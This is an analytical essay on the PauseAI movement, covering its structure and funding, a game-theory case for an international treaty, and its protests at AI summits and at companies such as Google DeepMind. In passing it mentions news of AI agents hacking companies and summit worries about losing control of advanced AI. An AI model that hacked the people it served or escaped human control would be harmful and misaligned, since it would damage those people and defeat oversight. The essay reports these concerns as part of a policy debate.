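# Why PauseAI protests at AI companies and summits but asks for a global treaty

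## What is PauseAI, and why does it want a treaty between governments?

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to halt the training of more powerful general-purpose AI until developers know how to make it safe and the public can keep it under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members demonstrate outside AI companies and around the AI summits, the intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They also write to and meet politicians, and their ultimate demand is a treaty between governments.

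### People, structure and money

The call for a pause is slightly older than PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least six months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had just released. If the labs refused, the letter asked governments to step in. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. PauseAI's name echoes the letter, but the group directs its demand to governments and wants the pause to last until a condition is met, rather than for a minimum term.

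Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2023 he put his job as head of a software firm on hold. PauseAI's first public action, according to its *About Us* page, was a protest by a handful of people outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

PauseAI Global coordinates the movement, and national chapters run most of their own work under a brand licence that PauseAI Global can revoke. The fullest account of this structure is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 strategy post by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes. It counts more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred new volunteer applications a month. Fournes, a former AI engineer who had spent two unpaid years building the French chapter, became chief executive in December 2025. Before then, a shifting group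 of around twenty people set the movement's direction. A small paid team now sets it and answers to a board that Meindertsma chairs.

PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. PauseAI lists her among its national leads, but da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI US has its own leadership and approach, and that their post does not cover it. Some readers objected that outsiders see one name and will judge each organisation by what the other does.

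PauseAI has done all of this on less than $600,000 since 2023. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute, which has given it a grant, spent $17 million in 2024 alone. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that the money would run out in October and that the organisation needed $300,000 a year just to survive. Fournes then told a worried reader that a new donation should fund two more months, until December, and that the organisation would go back to running on volunteers if fundraising failed. It is unclear whether PauseAI Global has found the money since.

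Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course à l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported that PauseAI's French chapter had called a march in support of a treaty for 14 November, from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. A week later, hundreds of people marched in London with PauseAI UK, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. This shows that the chapters were active, but it is weak evidence about the head office, because chapters now raise their own funds. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and its Joseph Miller wrote that PauseAI Global could pay for it only until the end of June 2026. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups very underfunded compared with other AI safety work.

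### The race argument

PauseAI's case for a treaty, set out in its *Theory of Change*, starts with a claim about incentives. The best-performing model sells for far more than its competitors, so every company wants to build it first. Governments expect economic and strategic power from leading, so each wants its own companies ahead. People inside the labs tend to understand the dangers but have incentives to make systems more capable. Even a politician who understood the risk might not slow AI down at home, because doing so would mean losing those benefits. PauseAI calls this race dynamics, meaning that each developer or country keeps going because it expects its rivals to.

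A small game shows the structure. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to pause or to race.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

*Author's own illustration; the numbers come from no source.*

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from a joint pause. Persuading them that a joint pause is a good idea would not change this, since both already think so.

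Suppose racing now carries an expected penalty of *p*, which is the chance of getting caught times the size of the sanction. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 − *p* by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 − *p* by racing. Pausing is better for A in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the sanction has to be greater than 2. If they catch one in ten, it has to be greater than 10.

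A company has no means of imposing such a penalty on its competitors. A government can impose it on every company in its territory, but it has no such power over companies abroad, and da Rui and Fournes add that a pause fails if developers can simply train their systems outside its jurisdiction. So PauseAI wants an agreement between governments, with an international agency that would have to approve large training runs. (It also names another route, pressure on the few firms that control the production of AI chips.)

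The table assumes that a lone racer wins something worth having. PauseAI fears that the winner of this race may die along with everyone else, and a player who shared that fear would put the lone racer's payoff well below 4. If that payoff is 2, pausing becomes the best answer to a rival who pauses (3 against 2), while racing is still the best answer to a rival who races (1 against 0). Each player then needs assurance that the other will pause, more than a threat of punishment.

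Da Rui and Fournes sort the real players in a similar way. Some leaders think the race is inevitable and stay in it because they fear that leaving would lead to a worse outcome. They need to see a way out that their peers will take too. Others are reckless and will gamble everyone's lives for a chance of winning, so a treaty has to bind them against their will. Many more people, inside and outside government, have not noticed the problem at all. How strict a treaty has to be depends on the mix of these groups. Inspections might be enough for a frightened rival, but sanctions are needed for a reckless one.

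### Two treaties as precedents

PauseAI writes, "We banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs through a treaty," and concludes that governments can ban superhuman AI in the same way. A 1995 protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, a family of refrigerants and propellants that destroy the ozone layer. PauseAI is right that a small group of countries often starts such a treaty and others then join.

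The comparison is weaker on incentives. CFCs were useful, but chemical companies could sell substitutes. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch, so countries gained little by staying out. Cheating also left traces in the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. A training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Under the laser ban, armies gave up a weapon that hardly any of them had fielded. The ban has no inspection regime, and presumably doesn't need one because an army gains so little by cheating.

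The temptation to defect is much larger with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), by PauseAI's own account of what leadership is worth. If the lone racer's payoff in the table rises from 4 to 10, the expected penalty must exceed 7 before pausing becomes the better reply to a rival who pauses. With even odds of detection, the sanction itself must exceed 14. The two treaties are good evidence that states can give up a technology together when defecting gains them little, but they don't give much reason to expect that a treaty of the same strength would hold for AI.

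Da Rui and Fournes come close to conceding this. Their own precedent is human cloning, on which they say governments reached a moratorium with no strong constituency behind it, and they add that AI needs one because the incentives to press on are so strong. (Cloning is not much of a precedent for a treaty anyway, as the UN General Assembly's declaration of 2005 binds no one.)

### Information or voters

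PauseAI's view of what would make governments sign a treaty has shifted. In its theory of change, the core problem in politics is a lack of information and a failure to take in the danger emotionally. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes argued instead that policy groups already brief politicians well and that some politicians are already convinced. They argued that these politicians lack a constituency of voters who organise around the issue and whom politicians can see and count.

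The main example comes from a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. One politician is thin evidence, and her request could also have been a polite way to decline.

The mechanism they describe is still plausible. Fournes takes it from his years in quantitative finance, where a fund manager who loses money alone goes broke but one who loses it when the whole market falls keeps his clients. A politician who speaks up early about AI takes a similar risk alone, and a visible body of voters makes that risk a shared one. This is also why da Rui and Fournes do not worry about clumsy letters from supporters. Experts make the argument, and the letters only need to show that people care enough to write and will remember the issue at the next election.

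There does seem to be public concern for such a movement to organise. Wiblin (2026) notes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, commenting under the strategy post, recalled a first meeting at which a politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI.

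Public support is only part of what da Rui and Fournes think a treaty requires. They list five conditions:

- a public mandate visible enough to make signing politically rewarding
- a consensus among elites that pausing is the responsible position
- enough political will in several major powers that staying out looks unattractive
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action

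PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and readiness for a sudden event, and leaves most of the rest to experts and policy organisations.

A sceptic could object that public opinion has little influence on a decision that a few people in Washington and Beijing would take. A reader from the French AI safety centre CeSIA noted that the US administration had banned Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, without any visible public constituency pushing for it. Fournes conceded that it is too strong to claim that policymakers never act without a constituency, but he defended a narrower claim. A binding, durable and internationally coordinated pause would constrain a powerful industry and conflict with governments' wish for supremacy, so even sympathetic politicians will not pursue one without public pressure in its favour. Another president can also quickly undo a measure that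 was ordered without a constituency.

The narrower claim is better. A treaty's penalties have to stay credible for years, through several changes of government, and organised voters could help with that. But this is a better explanation of how a treaty might last than of how one would begin.

Another reader questioned where PauseAI works. Frontier AI is developed in the US and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI works in neither (PauseAI US is a separate body). The reader guessed, while admitting to having no evidence, that a treaty is three times as likely to go through if it starts with American policymakers as with Australian ones. Volunteers in Australia replied that they can only lobby where they live, and that countries outside the US-China rivalry can propose options that neither power would have to treat as a surrender. That may be so, but PauseAI has no organised presence in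 Asia yet.

### Would China and the United States join?

Da Rui and Fournes dispute the common objection that a treaty is hopeless because China will race whatever anyone else does. They argue that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, since American hawks use it to justify racing and China then responds in kind. They also see signs of caution in Beijing. In 2024 a Communist Party plenum called for systems to oversee AI safety, and in 2025 China added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework. Leading Chinese scientists have also signed warnings about catastrophic risk. But Da Rui and Fournes also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres, which suggests less caution.

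Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in September 2026 and again in November. After three days of talks in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News reported no major breakthroughs in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term.

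That same day, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said that the United States opposed global AI regulation. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, even as the two countries compete for supremacy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Just before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new limits among the threats to the détente.

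These statements reverse the usual objection, since it was the American government that openly rejected global rules. But Xi risked little by saying what he did, and coordination on safety falls far short of a halt in training. The incident channel and the understanding about military decisions show that the two governments can agree on something to do with AI, but neither slows the race or adds anything to *p* in the table.

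### Could a pause backfire?

PauseAI (2024) admits in its proposal that a pause "can backfire if it is not done properly". The most obvious way this could happen is if the pause binds only those who are already careful. If American labs stop and Chinese labs continue, China takes the lead and the danger remains. Da Rui and Fournes list this failure mode as "West pauses, China wins", and their main safeguard is the treaty PauseAI demands, which would bind everyone. Such a treaty answers the objection, but demanding one does not help if politicians respond to public pressure with something weaker and more local.

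Critics also worry that the movement could be captured. One reader relayed the argument that better-organised interests can steer the political will a mass movement creates, so that the resulting rules entrench the biggest AI companies or leave China alone in the lead. Fournes answers that a movement with one precise demand is much harder to capture. But a precise demand protects the movement's message better than it protects a treaty, because PauseAI leaves most of the drafting to other organisations.

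Some people fear the opposite, a pause that goes too far. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little, and that a society which stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget to start again. Her argument addresses the fear of a pause that is too broad or too long, but not the fear of one that is too narrow, which is the basis of the worry about China.

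A pause could also become less effective over time. Training gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve, so a rule that covers only expensive training runs will cover less and less. PauseAI proposes considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on progress in hardware, which would be far more intrusive than the policy on its placards.

### Should one country go first?

PauseAI has given different answers on whether a country should pause alone. In its 2024 proposal, it wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and it singled out the United States and California. A few lines later, it wrote that nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for a long time while others do not. In its theory of change, it tells readers not to expect a local pause. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in 2026 that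 the demand is "never a unilateral pause", meaning a halt by one country or company regardless of what others do. In a later appeal, Fournes called for Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi and for Britain to convene a summit for such a treaty, and added that every other government "can act within their own borders".

These positions are partly consistent. One can think that a country ought to pause and still predict that it won't, and a country can act within its borders without pausing. The doubts in the proposal are about pauses that last "a long time", so perhaps PauseAI had in mind a short halt by the leading country to get talks started. But the 2024 call for the United States to pause right now contradicts the 2026 promise never to ask for a unilateral pause. The race argument supports the 2026 position, because in the table a player who pauses alone risks getting 0 while the other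 gets 4.

PauseAI also has a practical reason to clear this up. Da Rui and Fournes would see people quoting PauseAI's own materials in support of the race as an early sign that the "West pauses, China wins" failure is under way. The sentence about the United States in the 2024 proposal would be easy to quote this way.

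## What did the protests around AI summits ask for, and what followed?

Governments meet to negotiate treaties, but in the spring of 2023 none had called a summit on the risks of advanced AI. PauseAI writes that its primary goal was to convince a government to host one, because it saw no other way to "a true pause".

PauseAI first called for an international summit on AI safety on 23 May 2023, when five people stood in front of Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels during an event on AI. Microsoft's lobbyists deal with politicians who could call such a summit, though the company itself could not.

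### The five-week claim

The British government announced its summit on 7 June 2023, 15 days after the Brussels protest. PauseAI says the announcement came "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest", but the earliest protest on its own list began only 19 days before the announcement. That list has two protests before Brussels, one outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Five weeks before the announcement was 3 May, so perhaps the writer counted from the group's founding.

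The real gap between the protests and the announcement is shorter than PauseAI claims, which makes it harder to believe that the protests had any influence. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, says that only he and one other person attended the first London protest. In the same weeks, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Either the meeting or the statement is more likely to have influenced Sunak than seven protesters in two cities. PauseAI doesn't say that it caused the announcement, though a reader could easily take its sentence that way, and it offers no evidence that anyone in government noticed the protests.

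### Bletchley Park, November 2023

After Britain agreed to host a summit, the protesters turned to what the summit should decide. They gathered in Parliament Square the day after the announcement and three more times in London by mid-July. International protests followed on 21 October. On 1 November, PauseAI demonstrated at Bletchley Park as the delegates met. PauseAI wanted the delegates to start work on a treaty for a pause.

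The movement was tiny, although many people supported its demand when polled. Shortly before the summit, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another group that wanted a pause, reported that a British petition for a worldwide moratorium had 48 signatures. It also cited a poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI in which 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

About a hundred people attended the summit. The European Union and all 28 countries there, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they listed problems of controlling such systems among the risks. They agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and develop national policies, which they accepted might differ, but no country took on an obligation to limit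 anything.

Meindertsma called the declaration a small first step and said that the world needed binding treaties. That seems fair. PauseAI had wanted a summit, and this one included both of the leading AI powers, with two more summits to follow. But the treaty talks that were supposed to be the point of a summit had not begun.

### Seoul, May 2024

For months, all PauseAI knew about the next summit was that it would be a "virtual mini summit", and some ministers did not plan to attend. On 13 May 2024, eight days before it opened, protesters in thirteen countries asked their ministers to go and to begin negotiating a treaty towards a pause. The countries included the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. Meindertsma said that the delegates were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race". (Some placards in San Francisco had a different audience and urged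 OpenAI's staff to quit.)

The main result was that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit that would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

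On paper, these commitments are the closest any of the summits has come to a pause. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The commitments therefore do little to reduce the pressure on companies to race each other. PauseAI dismissed them, saying that companies had ignored earlier voluntary promises, and its British chapter later accused Google DeepMind of breaking these too.

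Governments did less than the protesters asked. Ministers from 27 countries signed a statement promising to work out proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the next summit, but no government opened treaty negotiations.

### Paris, February 2025

France postponed its summit from November 2024 to February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks. It also objected to the summit's leader, Anne Bouverot, who had compared worries about AI safety to worries about the millennium bug. Before the summit, PauseAI thought it increasingly unlikely that the event would lead to the regulation it wanted.

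In the meantime, the American government had called a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The institutes' network had ten initial members, and PauseAI called China's absence a missed opportunity. The meeting dealt with safety more directly than the Paris summit was likely to, but a treaty to halt the race was unlikely to start there without China.

PauseAI's *Next International Protest* announced demonstrations between 7 and 11 February in eighteen places, including Paris, New York, Melbourne, Kinshasa and N'Djamena. Organisers had yet to settle the details for Zürich and Milan. The protesters wanted delegates to make safety the focus of the summit, work on treaties to reduce serious risks and plan international bodies to enforce those treaties. PauseAI still wanted a pause but did not include it in these proposals. It was now trying first to get safety back on the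 agenda.

The protests around the Paris summit did not succeed. Sixty-one countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it did not include the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". PauseAI Australia's volunteers later quoted him in their 2026 petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*.

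The same volunteers trace their work to the Melbourne protest against the Paris summit, which one of them started and which inspired another to found a group in Canberra. So the protests against the summit helped build the movement, even though they had no visible effect on the summit itself.

### New Delhi, February 2026

For the India AI Impact Summit, PauseAI put most of its effort into emails and a petition. Twelve chapters took part in the campaign, its first to be coordinated internationally. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* offered a tool that drafted a personal message to the people who shape a country's position on AI. Supporters answered a couple of questions, checked the draft and sent it from their own address, which took about a minute. Da Rui and Fournes count thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

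Participation varied a lot between countries. The petition had reached 1,000 signatures a week before the leaders met, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026), and the counter on its Australian version later showed 6,796. But PauseAI's Australian chapter reported only 70 signatures and 70 emails of its own, so the counter probably combined signatures from several countries. Seventy emails might get a minister's attention on a subject that voters rarely write about, but they represent a small share of Australia's electorate of about 18 million.

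The protesters demanded mandatory independent safety tests before companies deploy the most powerful systems, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments between countries. These demands also did not include a pause. The Australian petition came closer, as it asked for "red lines" that would determine when development must stop. It also cited a call by twelve Nobel laureates and hundreds of experts for governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, which governments had not done by early December.

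There is a good argument for asking a delegate for something more modest than a halt in training, since a delegate might agree to it. But it blurs the one precise demand that is Fournes's safeguard against capture. A minister who read these emails would have learned that some voters wanted stricter testing and enforcement, and could have met their demands without pausing anything. PauseAI returned to its main demand by calling a demonstration outside the European Parliament for 23 February, three days after the summit ended, to ask the EU to start negotiations on a pause treaty.

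At New Delhi, 92 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock* saw real ambition in the number of signatories but noted that the text was voluntary and non-binding. The declaration's preamble, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. A month before the summit, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) said that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". Amnesty International, which approaches AI as a human rights issue rather than an extinction risk, responded to the summit by calling on states to adopt binding guardrails.

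Da Rui and Fournes consider the campaign a successful test of PauseAI's infrastructure. That is reasonable for a first attempt to coordinate a dozen chapters, though it is a much lower standard than changing what governments sign.

### Downing Street, September and November 2026

PauseAI UK held its next large protests without waiting for a summit. On 15 September, its supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had just warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. News stories about AI agents hacking companies had also been prominent. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Miller told him that PauseAI's request was easier to meet than action on climate change, because nobody would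 have to stop using energy and companies would only have to refrain from developing the next generation of AI.

On the same day, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology and was ready to work with other countries. She was referring to warnings from inside the industry, which had also brought people to the protest, so there is little reason to think the protest prompted her remarks. The same news led to a PauseAI rally in Berlin, which Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* described as one of the first of its kind in Germany.

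On 21 November, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, both put the turnout at about 1,000, and Mills added that PauseAI called it its largest rally. A report from London by Anadolu Agency's Turkish service, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, put it only in the hundreds. Even at the lower end, the march was probably larger than PauseAI's previous record, a London march of about 300 people in February. Much of that growth probably came from the September news, the kind of sudden event PauseAI tries to be ready for.

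The reports also differ on what the marchers wanted. CiudadCCS described a demand for a treaty to pause training of the most advanced models, while Anadolu Ajansı reported that speakers urged the British government to regulate AI more strictly. Both accounts are probably accurate. Stricter regulation is much closer to what British politicians are already discussing. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI law and an independent regulator, and the government has raised the idea of binding controls on the leading developers. Britain had no AI-specific law as of October, and it could pass one without doing anything to start treaty talks.

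Downing Street still makes sense as a target for a treaty campaign. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a pause needs a government with enough standing to convene the others, as Britain did at Bletchley. But other groups march there too, and a minister may not notice which of them asked for a treaty. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people along the same route, and Mills reported that they wanted controls on data centres as well as on AI.

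### Can a summit start a treaty?

An objection to PauseAI's interest in summits is that four of them have produced only voluntary texts. The number of signatories has grown from 28 countries at Bletchley to 92 countries and organisations at New Delhi, but catastrophic risk has received less attention, so the summits do not seem to be making even slow progress towards a treaty.

PauseAI agrees that the commitments so far have been "voluntary, vague, and unenforceable", but argues that binding agreements have few other places to begin. The ozone treaties give this some support. In 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which put no binding limits on CFCs, and two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did. But at Vienna, governments also agreed to keep working on a protocol, and the UN Environment Programme brought their negotiators together between the big meetings.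 Governments at the AI summits have given negotiators no such mandate, and each new host can change the agenda, as France did.

PauseAI's stronger claim, that a summit is the only way to a pause, is right in that governments have to meet, but they don't have to meet at these summits. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding AI treaty for signature, and the United States, Britain and the EU all signed it. Governments negotiated that treaty outside the summit series, though it is no substitute for what PauseAI wants, because it does not limit training and China is not a party. Trump and Xi's talks are another possible starting point, and they involve the two countries that matter most.

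The summits can produce a text that the United States and China will both sign, as both did at Bletchley and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. After New Delhi, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported speculation that it would take place in July rather than February. That gives PauseAI time to ask for something more specific than a renewed focus on safety, such as a mandate for officials to start drafting a treaty and to keep meeting after the summit.

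## Why protest outside AI companies that are not expected to stop alone?

PauseAI began protesting at AI companies in its first month, although its race argument implies that a company that paused alone would let a rival take the lead. The protests therefore make sense only if they achieve something even when the company refuses, or if the protesters ask for something the company could do on its own.

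PauseAI says that protests attract new members and raise awareness, and that even a small one can get very good press coverage because the subject is new. Protests also show politicians that some voters are worried, which is central to da Rui and Fournes's strategy. PauseAI's activists say politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue matters so much. Protests can do all this without the company's cooperation. A company can also keep its existing safety promises whatever its competitors do, and PauseAI UK built its best-known campaign around holding a company to such promises. The Dutch firm ASML is a different kind of target because the whole industry depends on its chip-printing machines.

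### The first protests at DeepMind and OpenAI

PauseAI (2023) planned its first protest at Google DeepMind's London office as a lawful gathering on the pavement, with an "informative, inclusive and even humorous" tone. It wanted to call for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can), put social pressure on AI companies and set a precedent for regular protests. One suggested slogan was "Global AI treaty, now", although Google could not deliver a treaty. The DeepMind protest had two dates, and on the weekend between them the protesters planned to recruit outside a conference of effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI.

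The organiser, Alistair Stewart, hoped for up to 30 people, but only Joseph Miller joined him, by Miller's account. The protest still got into a local newspaper, the Islington Tribune, and Miller went on to run PauseAI UK.

On 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office as staff left work, VentureBeat reported. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US organised the protest with Sam Kirchner of No AGI, a group that opposed AGI even if developers could make it safe. Elmore wanted a global, indefinite pause until AGI was safe, and protesters pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to quit. The protesters' most specific demand was that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon. OpenAI had just removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and Elmore argued that a company that changes its own rules so easily needs outside regulation.

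OpenAI could have met the Pentagon demand alone, since dropping one client would hardly have set it back against its competitors. But the announcement didn't mention that the work OpenAI had disclosed was on open-source cybersecurity, along with talks about preventing suicide among veterans, or that its policy still banned using its models to develop weapons. Critics within the AI safety community called the message misleading, and Elmore later accepted that she had miscommunicated. The protest got several news stories, which PauseAI lists on its press page, but some of their headlines put the military question first.

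### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The protest at Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025 had a narrower complaint and better evidence. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI accuses it of violating two of them. In one, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the other, they promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in the testing.

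Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini said that the release was experimental and that Google had already tested the model. But TIME pointed out that by then Google had offered it to hundreds of millions of free users. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also broken a promise it made at the White House in 2023 by not publishing a report. Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had been involved. Google published a short report 22 days after the release and a longer version on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

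PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of the first commitment and the letter of the second, which seems about right. Under the first, Google could say that it tested the model before release, and "as appropriate" lets a company decide how much outside evaluation it needs. The words "if at all" in the second would allow Google to answer that no government took part, but not to leave the question unanswered.

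The protesters staged a mock trial of Google on the office's doorstep. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the group made three demands:

- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it
- it should publish a timetable for future safety reports
- for each model, it should name the government agencies and independent testers involved and say when they did their tests

PauseAI added that its ultimate goal was still a moratorium. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, told Loubser that Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention" (*Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*). Google replied that it was committed to developing AI safely and would keep providing information about its models, but it did not accept any of the demands.

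PauseAI calls the protest its biggest up to then. It had forecast more than 100 people, but Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* later put the turnout at a few dozen. PauseAI held its first training conference in London that month, for about 60 volunteers from around the world, and one protester had flown in from Philadelphia. So the crowd probably included many committed activists and not that many British voters.

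On 29 August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the three demands to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it at publication, and 63 have signed it now. They come from more than ten parties and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Only 14 of the 63 sit in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, while 22 sit in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

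PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the letter, which is the kind of pressure da Rui and Fournes want to build. But members of the Lords have no constituents to pressure them. The letter also doesn't mention a pause, so signing it isn't evidence of support for one.

### Did the campaign change what Google did?

Google DeepMind insisted that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also told TIME that the Institute received the model only after its release, and named three of the other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

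This disclosure is the most likely effect of the letter. Google had withheld the names since April, then gave them to a journalist who was writing about the letter. There is weaker evidence that the street protest had an effect. Google published a longer report in late June, but it had already promised one in May.

When Google released its next major model in November, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the company had given the Institute early access, and they named the same three firms among the independent assessors. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outsiders tested a similar earlier version of the model. PauseAI UK has drawn attention to the order of events, and the change addresses one of the letter's main complaints. But the announcement did not meet the other demands, because it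 gave no dates for the tests, no definition of deployment and no timetable for later reports.

There are other good explanations for the early access. Google already had a testing partnership with the Institute, which Google DeepMind (2025) expanded into wider research in December. A memorandum with the UK government also included a promise of closer work with the Institute. Agreements like these usually take time to negotiate, so the early access may have come out of the same talks. Google had also joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 30 July (TNW, 2026), a month before the letter. Journalists had been criticising Google since April, well before PauseAI got involved.

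Comparing Google with other companies would help show whether the letter influenced its decision. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had picked Google because it was nearby, and that other companies seemed to have broken promises too. If those companies had started giving the Institute early access at the same time, the letter would look less important. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked the British government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given equivalent access. The minister declined to give "a running commentary" on the models the Institute tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The letter may have contributed to Google's decision, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

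Even if PauseAI deserves full credit, earlier testing does not slow the race. Success also complicates its argument for regulation. Miller said voluntary commitments "are just not working", but if public shaming gets companies to honour them, they are working a little. He could fairly reply that it took five months and 60 parliamentarians to get Google to disclose a few names.

### Asking companies to back a pause

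On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK returned to its main demand by calling on chief executives to publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. It described the executives' support as a first step towards binding international regulation, and noted that Hassabis had already said he would support a pause in principle. The marchers also criticised the British government for passing no new AI law.

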